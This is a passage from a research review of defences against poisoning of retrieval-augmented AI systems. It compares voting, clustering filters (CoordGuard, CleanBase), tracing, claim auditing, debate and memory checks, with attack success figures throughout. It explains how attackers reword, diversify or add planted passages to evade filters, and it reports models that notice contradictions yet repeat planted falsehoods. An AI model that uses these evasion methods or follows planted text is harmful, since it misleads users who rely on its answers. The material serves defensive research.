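An embedding filter can catch reworded groups, but stricter settings also flag more honest passages. The most aggressive setting caught 98.6% of the groups and flagged 12.1% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. A more lenient setting caught 85.8% and flagged 1.8% of honest pairs. The most lenient flagged almost no honest pairs but caught only 2% of the groups. Ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs, so even an error rate of 1.8% per pair could remove honest passages fairly often.

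The filter can also help the attacker. In the tenant's original top five, it would remove the hardware shop's listing as a copy of the manual and keep the dealer's three differently worded pages, changing the count from three against two to three against one.

Even a perfect filter would leave one planted passage from each group, and a single passage was enough for the attack to succeed 48.4% of the time against the undefended system. Adding a vote to the filter might lower this rate towards the 22.8% in the table, but Li and colleagues did not test the combination.

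Rewording the planted passages to get past the filter also makes them more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, ten passages per question: six planted, two that supported the true answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer on 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were copies and on 22.8% when they were reworded, more than five times as often. The copies still did harm, since the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly and mostly declined to answer or gave a third answer on the rest.

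Li and colleagues also tested a variant that changes the reasons as well as the wording. The three passages still support one false answer, but each invents different evidence for it, and the pieces of evidence are incompatible. The attack's success rate against the undefended system rose from 55.8% to 67.8%, with increases in all four seeds. People generally trust a conclusion more when several separate lines of evidence support it, and a small language model responded in much the same way, even though the evidence could not all be true. Voting does not defend against this because it compares only the final answers. A checker that compared the reasons might detect the contradictions.

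### Retrieving more documents

Retrieving more passages to outnumber an attacker's three does little to protect an undefended model. Li and colleagues measured attack success rates of 53.1%, 54.3%, 52.4% and 51.7% with three, five, ten and twenty retrieved passages, respectively. Zou and colleagues found that an attack with five planted texts among fifty still succeeded on 41% to 43% of HotpotQA questions.

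Voting benefits much more from extra passages. With twenty passages, RobustRAG cut attack success from 51.7% to 20.5%, its best result in any of these experiments. Each extra honest passage can add a vote, and three planted passages can no longer form a majority.

That figure comes from a single seed and assumes the attacker plants only three passages. An attacker who expects the system to read twenty can plant more. In a data void, there may be no more honest pages to retrieve, in which case the extra places go to passages that don't contain the answer.

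Reading more passages has drawbacks even without an attack. With twenty passages, RobustRAG has to call the model twenty times. Small models may also perform poorly on long inputs. The undefended system answered 20.4% of clean questions correctly in the twenty-passage run, compared with 32.8% in the main experiment, although other differences between the two runs may explain some of the drop.

### Whether larger models would do better

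Li and colleagues tested only readers with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, behaved much like its predecessor. The attack succeeded on 52.8% of exposed questions without a defence and on 47.7% with a vote, in one run with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before it answers could behave differently.

Lee and Kim tested larger readers, namely GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 120 billion parameters. When six of the ten passages were planted, these models and a 7-billion-parameter one gave the attacker's answer on 16% to 22% of questions. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones above, because Lee and Kim count a success only if the model's whole answer matches the attacker's, whereas Li and colleagues count any reply that contains it.

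The share of correct answers is a better measure of the damage. It fell from 31–47% on clean questions to 12–19% on poisoned ones. Larger models were not clearly better at resisting the attacker's false answer. The 7-billion-parameter model repeated it least often, on 16.1% of questions, and declined to answer almost half the time. The 72-billion-parameter model from the same family declined less often and gave the false answer on 21.2%.

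None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, and all relied mainly on short factual questions and planted texts written by a language model. A patient attacker may be able to produce more effective texts. When Li and colleagues chose passages by first testing candidates on the reader, the attack's success rate against the undefended system rose from 59% to 74%, in a test with two seeds. On the other hand, every study gave the attacker an advantage by letting it know exactly which question the user would ask.

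A more capable model could make the votes from unpoisoned passages more reliable. It would be more likely to abstain when a passage doesn't contain the answer, where a small model guesses, so fewer stray votes would compete with the correct ones. It could do much less about the votes from planted passages. Each vote comes from a model that sees a single passage and has to answer from it, so if that passage gives the K2's life as ten years, a more capable model will also report ten years.

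## Experiments on detecting coordination among documents

Several newer defences look for small clusters of retrieved passages that are all close to the question and unusually close to one another. They treat such a cluster as a warning and remove it, whereas a vote treats the largest group of agreeing passages as the best evidence.

In a coordinated attack, each planted passage must resemble the question so that the retriever fetches it, and must support the same false claim as the others. Passages that do both tend to have similar embeddings, even when their wording differs. Lee and Kim call a group of reworded passages with one false answer polymorphic sybils, after the fake identities in a Sybil attack. In their test set, two passages in a group shared about a third of their words on average, yet a strict embedding filter caught most groups.

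### How CoordGuard scores passages

Li and colleagues built CoordGuard, a filter that checks retrieved passages before the model reads them. It needs no examples of attacks and does not try to work out which claims are true.

1. An embedding model measures how similar each passage $i$ is to the question ($s_i$) and how similar each pair of passages is ($S_{ij}$).
2. Each pair gets a weight, $W_{ij}=S_{ij}\cdot\min(s_i,s_j)$. Because of the minimum, a pair weighs little unless both passages are relevant to the question.
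3. The filter rescales the weights to $Z_{ij}=(W_{ij}-\text{median})/\text{MAD}$. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a weight from the median. A few extreme pairs barely change either number.
4. It links every pair with $Z_{ij}$ above 1.0. Passages connected by links, directly or through other passages, form a cluster. If there are no links, the filter leaves everything in place.
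5. It scores each cluster $C$ by multiplying the average similarity between its passages ($D$), their average similarity to the question ($R$) and a term that grows with the cluster's size:

$$\Phi(C)=D\cdot R\cdot\ln(1+|C|)$$

The filter has two modes. One always removes the cluster with the highest score. The other removes it only if the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets by running the filter on questions with no planted documents. A threshold at the 80th percentile, for instance, is higher than the scores for 80% of those questions.

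Suppose the top five results for the tenant's question are the dealer's three pages about the Tarnbrook K2, the manufacturer's manual and a fire service's page on alarms. In this invented example, their similarities to the question are 0.86 for the dealer's forum reply, 0.85 for the blog post, 0.84 for the comparison, 0.80 for the manual and 0.78 for the fire service's page.

| Pair | Similarity $S$ | Lower similarity to the question | Weight $W$ | $Z$ |
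|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reply, blog post | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.808 | 5.4 |
| Forum reply, comparison | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.790 | 4.9 |
| Blog post, comparison | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.781 | 4.6 |
| Forum reply, manual | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.648 | 0.4 |
| Blog post, manual | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.1 |
| Comparison, manual | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.632 | −0.1 |
| Manual, fire service | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.624 | −0.4 |
| Forum reply, fire service | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.608 | −0.9 |
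| Blog post, fire service | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.601 | −1.1 |
| Comparison, fire service | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.593 | −1.4 |

The median weight is 0.636 and the MAD is 0.0315. Only the three pairs of planted pages have weights above 1.0, so these pages form the only cluster, which scores $0.94\times0.85\times\ln 4\approx1.11$. If the filter removes the cluster, the model reads the manual and the fire service's page, and the tenant learns that her alarm lasts seven years.

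### Honest passages that look coordinated

Now suppose nobody has planted anything. The three pages that resemble each other are the manual, a shop's listing and a review that quotes the manual, and all three correctly give seven years. The other two pages are general advice. If the similarities are the same as before, every number in the table is also the same, so the filter removes the only pages that answer the question. A threshold can't separate the two cases, because both clusters score 1.11.

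The filter often finds clusters among honest passages. It compares each pair only with the other pairs for the same question, so some pair nearly always stands out. By definition, about half the weights lie at least one median absolute deviation (MAD) from the median, and a single weight that far above it is enough to create a cluster. When Li and colleagues ran the filter in its always-remove mode, it removed passages on 92% of poisoned questions and 90% of unpoisoned ones. On average, it removed about half of the five passages.

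The score distinguishes poisoned from unpoisoned questions slightly better than the presence of a cluster does. In a randomly chosen pair of one poisoned and one unpoisoned question, the poisoned one has the higher score 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% by chance.

### What the filter prevents and what it costs

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard with the same Natural Questions cases and the same 7-billion-parameter model that they used to test voting. They tried two embedding models, e5 and Contriever. The retriever also used Contriever.

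| Mode | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6% | 32.8% | 15.8% |
| Always remove, e5 | 16.7% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Always remove, Contriever | 21.1% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Threshold at the 80th percentile, Contriever | 33.1% | 31.5% | 21.2% |

Always removing the cluster is far more effective than voting, which left attack success at 51.2%. However, with e5, removal also reduces clean accuracy to 19.2%, compared with 15.5% when the model has no documents. The filter therefore eliminates nearly four fifths of the accuracy gained from retrieval.

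The thresholded mode looks like the better choice for most systems. If avoiding one of the attacker's answers matters as much as keeping one correct answer, always removing the cluster with e5 does more good than harm only when attackers target at least about a quarter of all questions. For the thresholded mode, that figure is about 5%. The thresholded mode also gives slightly more correct answers under attack. The main advantage of always removing the cluster is that the system gives fewer of the attacker's answers, but it often gives other wrong answers instead.

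An intervention is still weak evidence of an attack. In one test, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter intervened on 10% of unpoisoned questions. At that threshold, it intervened on 51% of poisoned ones. If attackers targeted 1% of questions, only about one intervention in twenty would involve a real attack. If the system displayed "these sources appear coordinated" at every intervention, most of these warnings would wrongly implicate honest publishers.

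CoordGuard reduces clean accuracy mostly on questions with few good sources. For 80% of the unpoisoned questions that it made the model get wrong, the filter removed a cluster containing all the supporting evidence. Passages that answer a narrow factual question tend to describe the same person or event, so they resemble both the question and each other. If only two or three of the five passages contain the answer, removing that cluster leaves the model without it. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of these losses, so removing copies beforehand would have prevented few of them.

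On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, the filter cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. A plausible reason for the small loss is that the honest evidence is spread over passages on different subjects, which are less likely to form one cluster. The filter therefore reduces clean accuracy least where the evidence is varied, and most for something like the Tarnbrook K2, where every honest page probably repeats the manual.

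The benefit comes from choosing the right passages to remove. On the same questions, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time when Li and colleagues removed the suspicious cluster, 46.9% when they removed the same number of passages at random, and 57.1% when they removed the least relevant ones. The exact score used to pick the cluster mattered little, since removing the largest cluster gave 14.4%. Coordinated passages are neither irrelevant nor isolated, so conventional filters that look for those traits removed all the planted passages in only 8% and 17% of attacks, respectively, compared with 73% for CoordGuard.

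The results also held when the planted passages had to be retrieved by a keyword search of the full collection. Always removing the cluster reduced attack success from 51.3% to 17.8%. The thresholded mode reduced it to 33.3% with a clean accuracy of 29.1%, both better than voting. The check takes about 33 milliseconds per question, under a tenth of the time the model takes to write its answer, whereas voting requires a separate answer for each passage.

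### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows how CoordGuard works could try to make the planted passages less alike, but ordinary rewording doesn't achieve this. In the test with paraphrased passages, attacks against the always-remove mode succeeded only 12.0% of the time.

More loosely related passages worked better. They succeeded 29.0% of the time against the filter and still succeeded 55.0% of the time against an undefended system. The attacker thus seems to have lost very little by loosening the coordination.

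Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who writes several candidates and keeps those with low CoordGuard scores. This raised the success rate against the always-remove mode from 18.0% to 21.9%. The rate reached 22.5% when the attacker also tested whether each candidate misled the model, even though the same selection made the attack much stronger against an undefended system. The thresholded mode remained effective at the 80th percentile. With a threshold at the 95th, the filter intervened on only 13% of the adapted attacks, down from 33%, and about half of all the adapted attacks succeeded.

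CoordGuard can handle planted passages that give incompatible reasons for the same false answer, but voting cannot. Using incompatible reasons made attacks on the undefended system more successful, but the success rate against CoordGuard stayed at about 15%. The passages still concerned the same subject, so they remained close to the question and to each other.

An attacker can also plant more passages. Planting five per question instead of three raised the success rate against the filter from 17.9% to 38.3%. If all of the top five passages are false, removing a cluster may leave other false passages behind.

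None of these attackers optimised their text against the complete system, so the results are better evidence about fairly casual attackers than about determined ones.

### One planted passage

A single planted passage can't form a cluster. When Li and colleagues held the question and the honest evidence fixed, attacks against the always-remove mode succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage, 6.7% with two, and 8.1% with three. This reverses the pattern in an undefended system.

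Even the 21.3% is less than half the rate without a defence. The most likely explanation is that a lone planted passage often resembles some honest ones, so it is grouped with them and the filter removes the whole cluster.

The result is worse when the honest passages form a cluster and the planted one stays outside it. Suppose the dealer publishes only the announcement that the manufacturer has extended the K2's life to ten years, and the assistant retrieves it along with the manual and the shop's listing. The manual and the listing closely resemble each other, so the filter may remove both and leave the model with the announcement. A vote among the three passages would have given the correct answer by two to one. A vote after the filter would not help, since it could count only the passages that remained.

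### Filling the gaps

Removing the planted passages doesn't supply the right answer. Lee and Kim tested a 72-billion-parameter model on questions it had answered correctly before the attack. When six of its ten passages were planted, the model still answered 30% correctly. It gave the attacker's answer on 26%, declined to answer 31% and gave some other wrong answer on 12%. The attack success rate counts only the attacker's answers, so it misses more than half of the correct answers lost.

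CoordGuard also looks less impressive under the same breakdown. Li and colleagues applied the always-remove mode to the 1,945 cases in which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer. The system still gave the attacker's answer in 12.2% of them, gave the right answer in only 21.0%, gave a different wrong answer in 60.8%, and declined to answer in 6.0%. When a small model has only two or three passages left and none contains the answer, it usually guesses.

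When Li and colleagues filled the places the filter had emptied with the most relevant passages from further down the search results, correct answers rose from 21.0% to 40.2% and the attacker's answers fell to 8.3%. On unpoisoned questions where the filter had removed an honest cluster, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 27.9%, above the 21.9% without any filter.

These figures come from favourable conditions, because the planted passages had skipped the keyword search and so could not appear further down its results. Two simpler repairs allowed planted text to return. Attack success rose back to 48.8% when one passage from the removed cluster was kept, and to 45.3% when the replacements came from the retriever's own ranking. When Li and colleagues deliberately allowed the removed passages back among the candidates for refilling, attack success reached 75.9%.

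A system should therefore replace the documents it removes with ones from a source the attacker is unlikely to have reached. A company might keep a separate collection of documents that its staff have reviewed. For a search agent, the next page of results for the same query is a much weaker choice, since the attacker can have pages there too.

### Other filters in the same test

Li and colleagues tested four other published defences against their attack. TrustRAG's first stage clusters the passages by embedding and filters out suspicious ones. It let 31.3% of attacks succeed, with a clean accuracy of 29.9%. CoordGuard, with a threshold chosen to keep clean accuracy above 30%, did slightly better, with 26.7% attack success and 30.2% clean accuracy. Adding TrustRAG's further stage, which uses model memory, lowered its attack success only to 27.0% and reduced clean accuracy to 21.7%.

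BiRD, which compares rankings in two directions, came close to CoordGuard's always-remove mode, with 18.2% attack success and a clean accuracy of 22.2%. When BiRD was tuned to preserve a clean accuracy of about 30%, 47.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27% to 30% for CoordGuard at that accuracy.

GRADA reorders the passages using a graph of how similar they are to each other, and can also weigh their relevance to the question. Attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time when relevance was left out and 35.2% when it was given the most weight. An increase is expected because attackers write planted passages to be relevant. In the same run, 15.3% of attacks succeeded against CoordGuard.

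SeCon-RAG splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. This makes sense if errors are scattered, but when an attacker poisons several sources, the more consistent cluster is often the attacker's. Attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time against SeCon-RAG, more often than against GRADA in the same run but less often than with no defence, so it can't have kept the attacker's cluster every time.

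Li and colleagues designed both CoordGuard and the attack in this comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately tested TrustRAG against five PoisonedRAG texts per question on Natural Questions, and it cut attack success from 88% to 1%. PoisonedRAG's texts share a component that gets them retrieved, which probably makes them easier to group than the passages Li and colleagues used. Jin and colleagues also found that TrustRAG lowered the share of unpoisoned questions for which at least one relevant document was retrieved, from an average of 66.0% to 55.4% over six collections.

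### Cleaning the collection in advance

CleanBase, a defence built by Jin and colleagues, scans the entire collection once, before anybody uses it, whereas the filters above run every time someone asks a question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours by embedding, then keeps only the links whose strength is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Finally, it looks for cliques, groups of at least three documents that all link to one another, and deletes every document in them.

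Without its middle step, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the honest documents in Natural Questions, because nearly every honest document belongs to some group of similar ones.

The full procedure missed 9.6% of the texts in the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever, and attack success on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 12%. It missed 72.6% of the texts in the version that optimises them for a known retriever, and those attacks still succeeded 73% of the time. With a different embedding model, the miss rate for the first version rose from 9.6% to 92.6%.

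CleanBase hardly affected ordinary accuracy. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of the unpoisoned documents in Natural Questions, which is still about 48,000. Jin and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm because other documents usually contain the same information.

To test this, they wrote questions about honest documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. Answer quality fell only from 83.4 to 82.8 with CleanBase, on a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference answer. However, one of the other detectors flagged nearly 28% of honest documents on average, compared with about 2% for CleanBase, so most of the questions must have been about documents that CleanBase had kept. The test provides little evidence about subjects covered only by three similar pages, where deletion would hurt most.

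Attackers can evade CleanBase by making their texts less similar to one another. When a language model reworded the PoisonedRAG texts to be as different as possible, CleanBase missed 41.4% of them on Natural Questions, and attack success rose to 52%. When attackers knew the embedding models and optimised their texts against them, CleanBase missed 96.1% of the texts, averaged over six collections, and reduced attack success only from 38.7% to 37.3%. CoordGuard has not been tested against this kind of attack, which is a reason for caution about its results too.

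The other way is to plant only one or two texts per question, too few to form a clique of three. Jin and colleagues point out that this weakens the attack. On a collection of financial questions, planting two texts instead of five lowered attack success from 42% to 29%. But in a controlled experiment by Li and colleagues, two planted passages misled an undefended model nearly as often as three.

CleanBase suits a company that controls its own document collection. The developer of a search agent can't scan the open web this way, but a search company could try something similar with its index.

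### Tracing planted texts after a wrong answer

When prevention fails, a developer may still be able to find the texts responsible. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called RAGOrigin, which starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer. Some of the same researchers developed the single-text attack CorruptRAG.

RAGOrigin ranks the collection by similarity to the question, works down the ranking in batches of five texts, and has the language model answer the question from each batch alone. It stops once at least half of the batches tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine. Searching past the original top five catches planted texts that ranked just below it and could cause the same error later.

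RAGOrigin then gives each remaining text three scores: how similar it is to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and how likely the model is to give the wrong answer after reading the text. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. It then clusters the texts into two groups by this average and labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

In tests with five question sets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest texts it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. With the flagged texts removed, the attacks almost never succeeded. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent. RAGForensics, a simpler tool that uses a language model to pick out the planted texts, did nearly as well on the five attacks designed to produce a particular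 wrong answer, but failed on the other four, which are designed to make the system refuse to answer.

These results are much better than the filters', but the task is easier. RAGOrigin starts with an answer already known to be wrong and looks for the texts that support it, whereas CoordGuard can use only the similarity between texts. Tracing also doesn't depend on planted texts resembling each other, so in principle it could find a single planted text.

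RAGOrigin depends on somebody noticing the error. The tenant has no reason to doubt that her alarm lasts ten years, and she may not find out until the alarm fails. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report honestly. If the dealer reported the correct answer of seven years as an error, RAGOrigin would look for the texts that support that answer, and the manual would be among the most likely to score highly. Before deleting anything, the developer would have to check the reported answer against a source outside the collection, such as a manual obtained directly from the manufacturer.

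## Experiments on auditing claims and checking them against model memory

CoordGuard and similar filters compare passages without identifying the claims in them. Other defences split the passages into claims and check each one before the system can use it. They may compare the claims with one another, or with something outside the retrieved documents, such as the model's memory or the publisher's record.

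### How Cordon-MAS scores a claim

Yu and colleagues built Cordon-MAS around the rule that the model writing the answer never reads the retrieved documents. The system divides the work among four components, all run by language models.

1. The extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short claims, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a source. A sentence about research demonstrating that coltsfoot supports sleep becomes "coltsfoot, supports, sleep", without the appeal to research.
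2. The auditor sees only these claims and gives each one a risk score.
3. The gate reads the claims that the auditor approved and decides whether they are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims.

The risk score for a claim $c$ is

$$R(c)=I(c)\,\big(1-S(c)\big)$$

A claim's influence $I$ is how much the answer changes when the system leaves the claim out. Its support $S$ is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim that scores above 0.65, approves one that scores 0.45 or less, and holds back anything in between. A high score means the claim changes the answer but has little support elsewhere, which is often true of a claim from a single planted page.

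Suppose five pages each make one claim about the life of the tenant's alarm, and every claim has an influence of 0.8.

| Pages retrieved | Claim | Support | Risk score | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted, four honest | Ten years (planted) | 0 of 4 | 0.80 | Reject |
| Three planted, two honest | Ten years (planted) | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | Approve |
| Three planted, two honest | Seven years (honest) | 1 of 4 | 0.60 | Hold back |

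With three planted pages, the audit removes the manual, so the synthesizer receives only the dealer's claims. An undefended system would at least have read the manual.

Influence would probably be lower in the second case, because removing one of the dealer's claims leaves two others that give the same answer. At an influence of 0.2, the auditor would approve all five claims, and the gate would have to detect the conflict. Collusion lowers a planted claim's score by raising its support and reducing its influence. Once 35% of the other claims agree with a claim, its score cannot exceed 0.65, so the auditor can no longer reject it outright.

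### Results for one planted document and for several

Yu and colleagues planted one document per question and tested about 50 questions from each of five collections. They counted an attack as successful if a second model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. Attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time against an undefended system, 16.8% against a debate between models, 14.3% against RobustRAG and 2.1% against Cordon-MAS.

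The 2.1% average depends heavily on which questions Yu and colleagues sampled. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the attack succeeded on 2.0% of the original 50 questions. On a fresh sample of 100, it succeeded 46.9% of the time against the same version of the auditor and 65.3% of the time against no defence. Adding an extra check to the auditor, described below, lowered its rate to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues consider the larger sample more reliable. Using the fresh samples for SciFact and Natural Questions would raise the average over the five collections from 2.1% to about 12%, not far below RobustRAG's 14.3%, although they did not run RobustRAG on the fresh samples.

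The single-document test also did not limit the retriever to one planted document per question. It returned 238 planted documents for the 50 SciFact questions, nearly five per question, presumably because it often fetched documents planted for other questions. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result on the fresh sample to questions for which the retriever returned more planted documents, many of which agreed with one another.

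They then tested attacks designed to defeat the audit. The most effective was coordinated poisoning, which they call collusion. It got past the auditor 70.3% of the time and through the whole system 63.3% of the time. An attack that only imitated the form of honest claims got through the whole system 16.7% of the time.

The 63.3% figure is the share of cases in which planted claims reached the synthesizer, and doesn't measure their effect on the final answers. In another test in the same paper, with one to five planted documents among the ten retrieved, the attack success rate stayed at or below 2%. However, that test counted an attack as successful when the answer cited a planted document, and it isn't clear that the planted documents supported one another. By the same measure, a single planted document succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended system on SciFact, compared with 36%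 to 65% in tests that judged the answers.

A more informative test examined the answers when each question had five planted documents, all presenting the same false claim as a recent correction. On SciFact, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with no defence and 60% with the original auditor, so cross-checking claims gave almost no protection against five documents that agreed.

### Noticing a contradiction and acting on it

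Yu and colleagues tested a simpler approach, instructing a model to compare the documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious claims and prefer "I don't know" when sources conflicted. On SciFact and Natural Questions, this reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24%. They write that in those 24% of cases, the model detected contradictions in its reasoning but still endorsed the planted claim, which they call a gap between monitoring and control.

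The gap is plausible, but these figures don't establish its size. They don't include a count of how many bad answers followed an explicit remark about a contradiction. The model also replied "I don't know" to 82% of attacked questions. This and the 24% add up to 106%, so if both figures cover the same questions, some replies must have both declined to answer and endorsed the claim.

A stricter version reduced the attack success rate to 10%. In the first call, the model classified the documents as safe or dangerous. If it classified them as dangerous, the program withheld them and the model answered from memory in a second call. This prevented the model from flagging the documents and then relying on them anyway. The stricter version needed twice as many calls and still failed whenever the classifier missed the attack and the model accepted the documents' claims.

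Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to how attention works in a transformer, the design behind current language models. To process each new word, the model takes a weighted average of information from the words before it. An instruction can reduce the weight on a planted passage but can't guarantee that it is zero. The model also has to attend to a passage to judge whether it is suspicious. They conclude that the only way to remove the passage's influence completely is to keep it away from the model, and they present this as an informal interpretation rather than a theorem.

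The conclusion about wrong answers doesn't follow from the premise about attention, though the premise is reasonable. Reading a false passage can also help a model reject it, and a small influence may not change the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model detected the conflict but chose the wrong side.

Their own test of the components also counts against the explanation. When they removed the auditor, the synthesizer still read only extracted claims, so it was still isolated from the planted text. Yet attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average, more often than against an undefended system in the main runs. If isolation were the main protection, removing the auditor should have done much less harm. Extraction may even help an attacker by turning a dubious web page into a plain statement of fact. Most of the protection seems to come from checking whether claims agree, and collusion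 defeats that check.

Some evidence suggests that models carry internal signs of poisoning that don't show in their answers. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It recognised about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones. However, the classifier learned from labelled attacks with five planted texts per question, so it may have learned to recognise contexts full of planted text, and the result doesn't show that the models represented the claims internally as false.

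### Debate between models

In a debate, several models answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. This should help if a mistake by one model is obvious to another, but it adds no new evidence about the question.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested MADAM-RAG, in which ten models each read one retrieved passage and debate the answer before another model writes the final reply. Korn planted one document per question and used 921 Natural Questions items for which the retriever also returned a passage with the correct answer. The planted document used a version of the CorruptRAG attack, which describes the correct answer as outdated. Korn counted an attack as successful if the reply gave the attacker's answer and not the correct one, and included only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

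When the attacker's passage claimed that other sources were out of date, attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time against ordinary RAG. They still succeeded 45.5% of the time against debate, even though nine of the ten debaters had passages the attacker hadn't written. Debate hardly helped against a false passage that made no claim about outdated sources. When the retriever returned such a passage, attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time against ordinary RAG and 44.7% against debate. Debate seems to have removed the extra persuasive power of the claim about outdated sources, but not the effect of the false statement itself.

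Debate answered only 56.6% of clean questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary RAG, and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. One likely reason is that many passages didn't contain the answer, so their debaters had little to contribute. Korn warns that the implementation differed from the original, so other versions may do better. An agent that could search the same collection repeatedly was about as resistant to the attack, at 43.8%, and answered 92.4% of clean questions correctly.

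A system that wrote code to compare passages from a much larger set, typically about 2,600, did best, at 24.4%. The number of honest passages may have helped as much as better reasoning did. The test also involved only one planted document, and a data void would have far fewer honest passages to compare.

Debaters noticed some conflicts. A judging model classified 21.6% of the attacked debate answers as both correct and explicit about the contradiction. Across the whole study, however, people agreed with only about half of such classifications, so the true figure may be nearer one in ten.

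Debate is even weaker against coordinated attacks. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, collusion raised the attack success rate against debate from 8% in the standard attack to 30% on SciFact, and from 6% to 26% on Natural Questions. The same paper also gives 24% and 38% for the standard attack on SciFact, so the exact figures are unstable. The increase makes sense, because when several debaters hold planted passages, each finds that others independently reached the same answer, which is normally a good reason to be more confident.

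### Declining to answer

Cordon-MAS gets part of its protection by declining to answer. It answered 60% of clean questions on average, from 40% on HotpotQA to 79% on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. The rate is lowest on HotpotQA because the extractor handles each document separately and loses facts that make sense only in combination.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the answers would have been wrong. From the figures of Yu and colleagues for clean questions, one can work out what happens per hundred:

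| Collection | Correct, no defence | Correct, Cordon-MAS | Wrong, no defence | Wrong, Cordon-MAS | Declined, Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46 | 64 | 30 | 3 | 26 |
| Natural Questions | 66 | 39 | 14 | 3 | 50 |
| MS MARCO | 67 | 64 | 12 | 4 | 21 |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On SciFact, the defence produced more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. On Natural Questions, it avoided 11 wrong answers but lost 27 correct ones. That trade-off might be acceptable for questions about medicine doses, where a wrong answer can injure someone, but few people would accept it in a general search tool.

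A system also has to decline the right questions. In the same experiments, TrustRAG declined clean questions more often than attacked ones (27% versus 12%), and the gap was wider on SciFact (46% versus 6%). Yu and colleagues suggest that it treats unusual but legitimate claims as suspect, while well-written planted text looks ordinary.

Coordinated poisoning exploits this weakness. Under collusion, the gate in Cordon-MAS judged the evidence sufficient 82.7% of the time, while the system answered 60% of clean questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets may differ, but a higher rate under collusion is to be expected. Honest pages are often incomplete or disagree about details, whereas an attacker can make every planted page complete and consistent, so the gate is less likely to decline.

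An attacker may also want the system to decline to answer. A rival who wants to hide how long the K2 really lasts could plant pages that give five, eight and twelve years. Even if no reader believes any of these figures, the attack succeeds if the assistant responds to the conflict by giving no answer. A more useful reply would state the disagreement and say where the manufacturer's manual is, so the tenant can still find out.

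### Model memory as a partly independent witness

Pages that an attacker plants after a model is trained can't change what it learned in training, so the model's memory can contradict them even when they all agree. That memory is only partly independent of the pages an agent finds, because most of the training data came from the same web. If the dealer's pages were online when developers collected that data, the model may have learned the false figure too.

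Yu and colleagues added a check against the model's memory to the auditor. The model rates how plausible each claim is, and a rating below 0.3 raises the risk score to at least 0.7, however many documents agree. The auditor also treats a doubtful claim as riskier when every document supports it.

On the fresh SciFact sample, the attack success rate fell from 46.9% to 26.5%. The original auditor approved nearly all the planted claims that the extractor found, and the new one approved 35% of them. Yu and colleagues describe this as a result about collusion, but the run used their standard attack on questions where many planted documents happened to agree. The test with five documents posing as corrections is closer to real collusion, and in that test the attack success rate fell from 60% to 26%.

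Checking claims against the model's memory helped where comparing sources had almost completely failed, but about a quarter of attacks still succeeded. SciFact also favours this method because its claims come from published research, much of which a large model has probably seen in some form.

TrustRAG's memory stage did much worse in experiments by Li and colleagues, where it lowered clean accuracy by nearly twice as many points as it lowered the attack success rate. If a point of each matters equally, the stage helps overall only when attackers target more than about two thirds of all questions. The small model in those experiments had little reliable memory to draw on.

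A system could use memory only for questions the model can answer unaided. Li and colleagues tested this by sending those questions to memory and the rest to CoordGuard. Accuracy under attack rose from 21.6% to 28.2% when they used the correct answers to identify which questions the model could answer. A real system doesn't have the correct answers, and almost all of the gain disappeared when they estimated this instead. Accuracy was 21.8% when the estimate came from the model's confidence in its own wording and 21.9% when it came from agreement among five of the model's answers. The model's confidence was lower, on average, for questions it could answer than for those it couldn't.

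In the probability model from the theory section, the usefulness of a memory check depends on the topic. With a 5% chance of an attacker, three agreeing pages raised confidence in a claim from 50% to 89%. Suppose the claim is about a well-known fact, and a check against the model's memory rejects 10% of true claims of this kind and 98% of false ones. A rejection then reduces the odds that the claim is true by a factor of about ten, and confidence falls to 46%. For an obscure product, the check might reject true and false claims equally often, say 20% of the time. A rejection then carries no information, and confidence stays at 89%.

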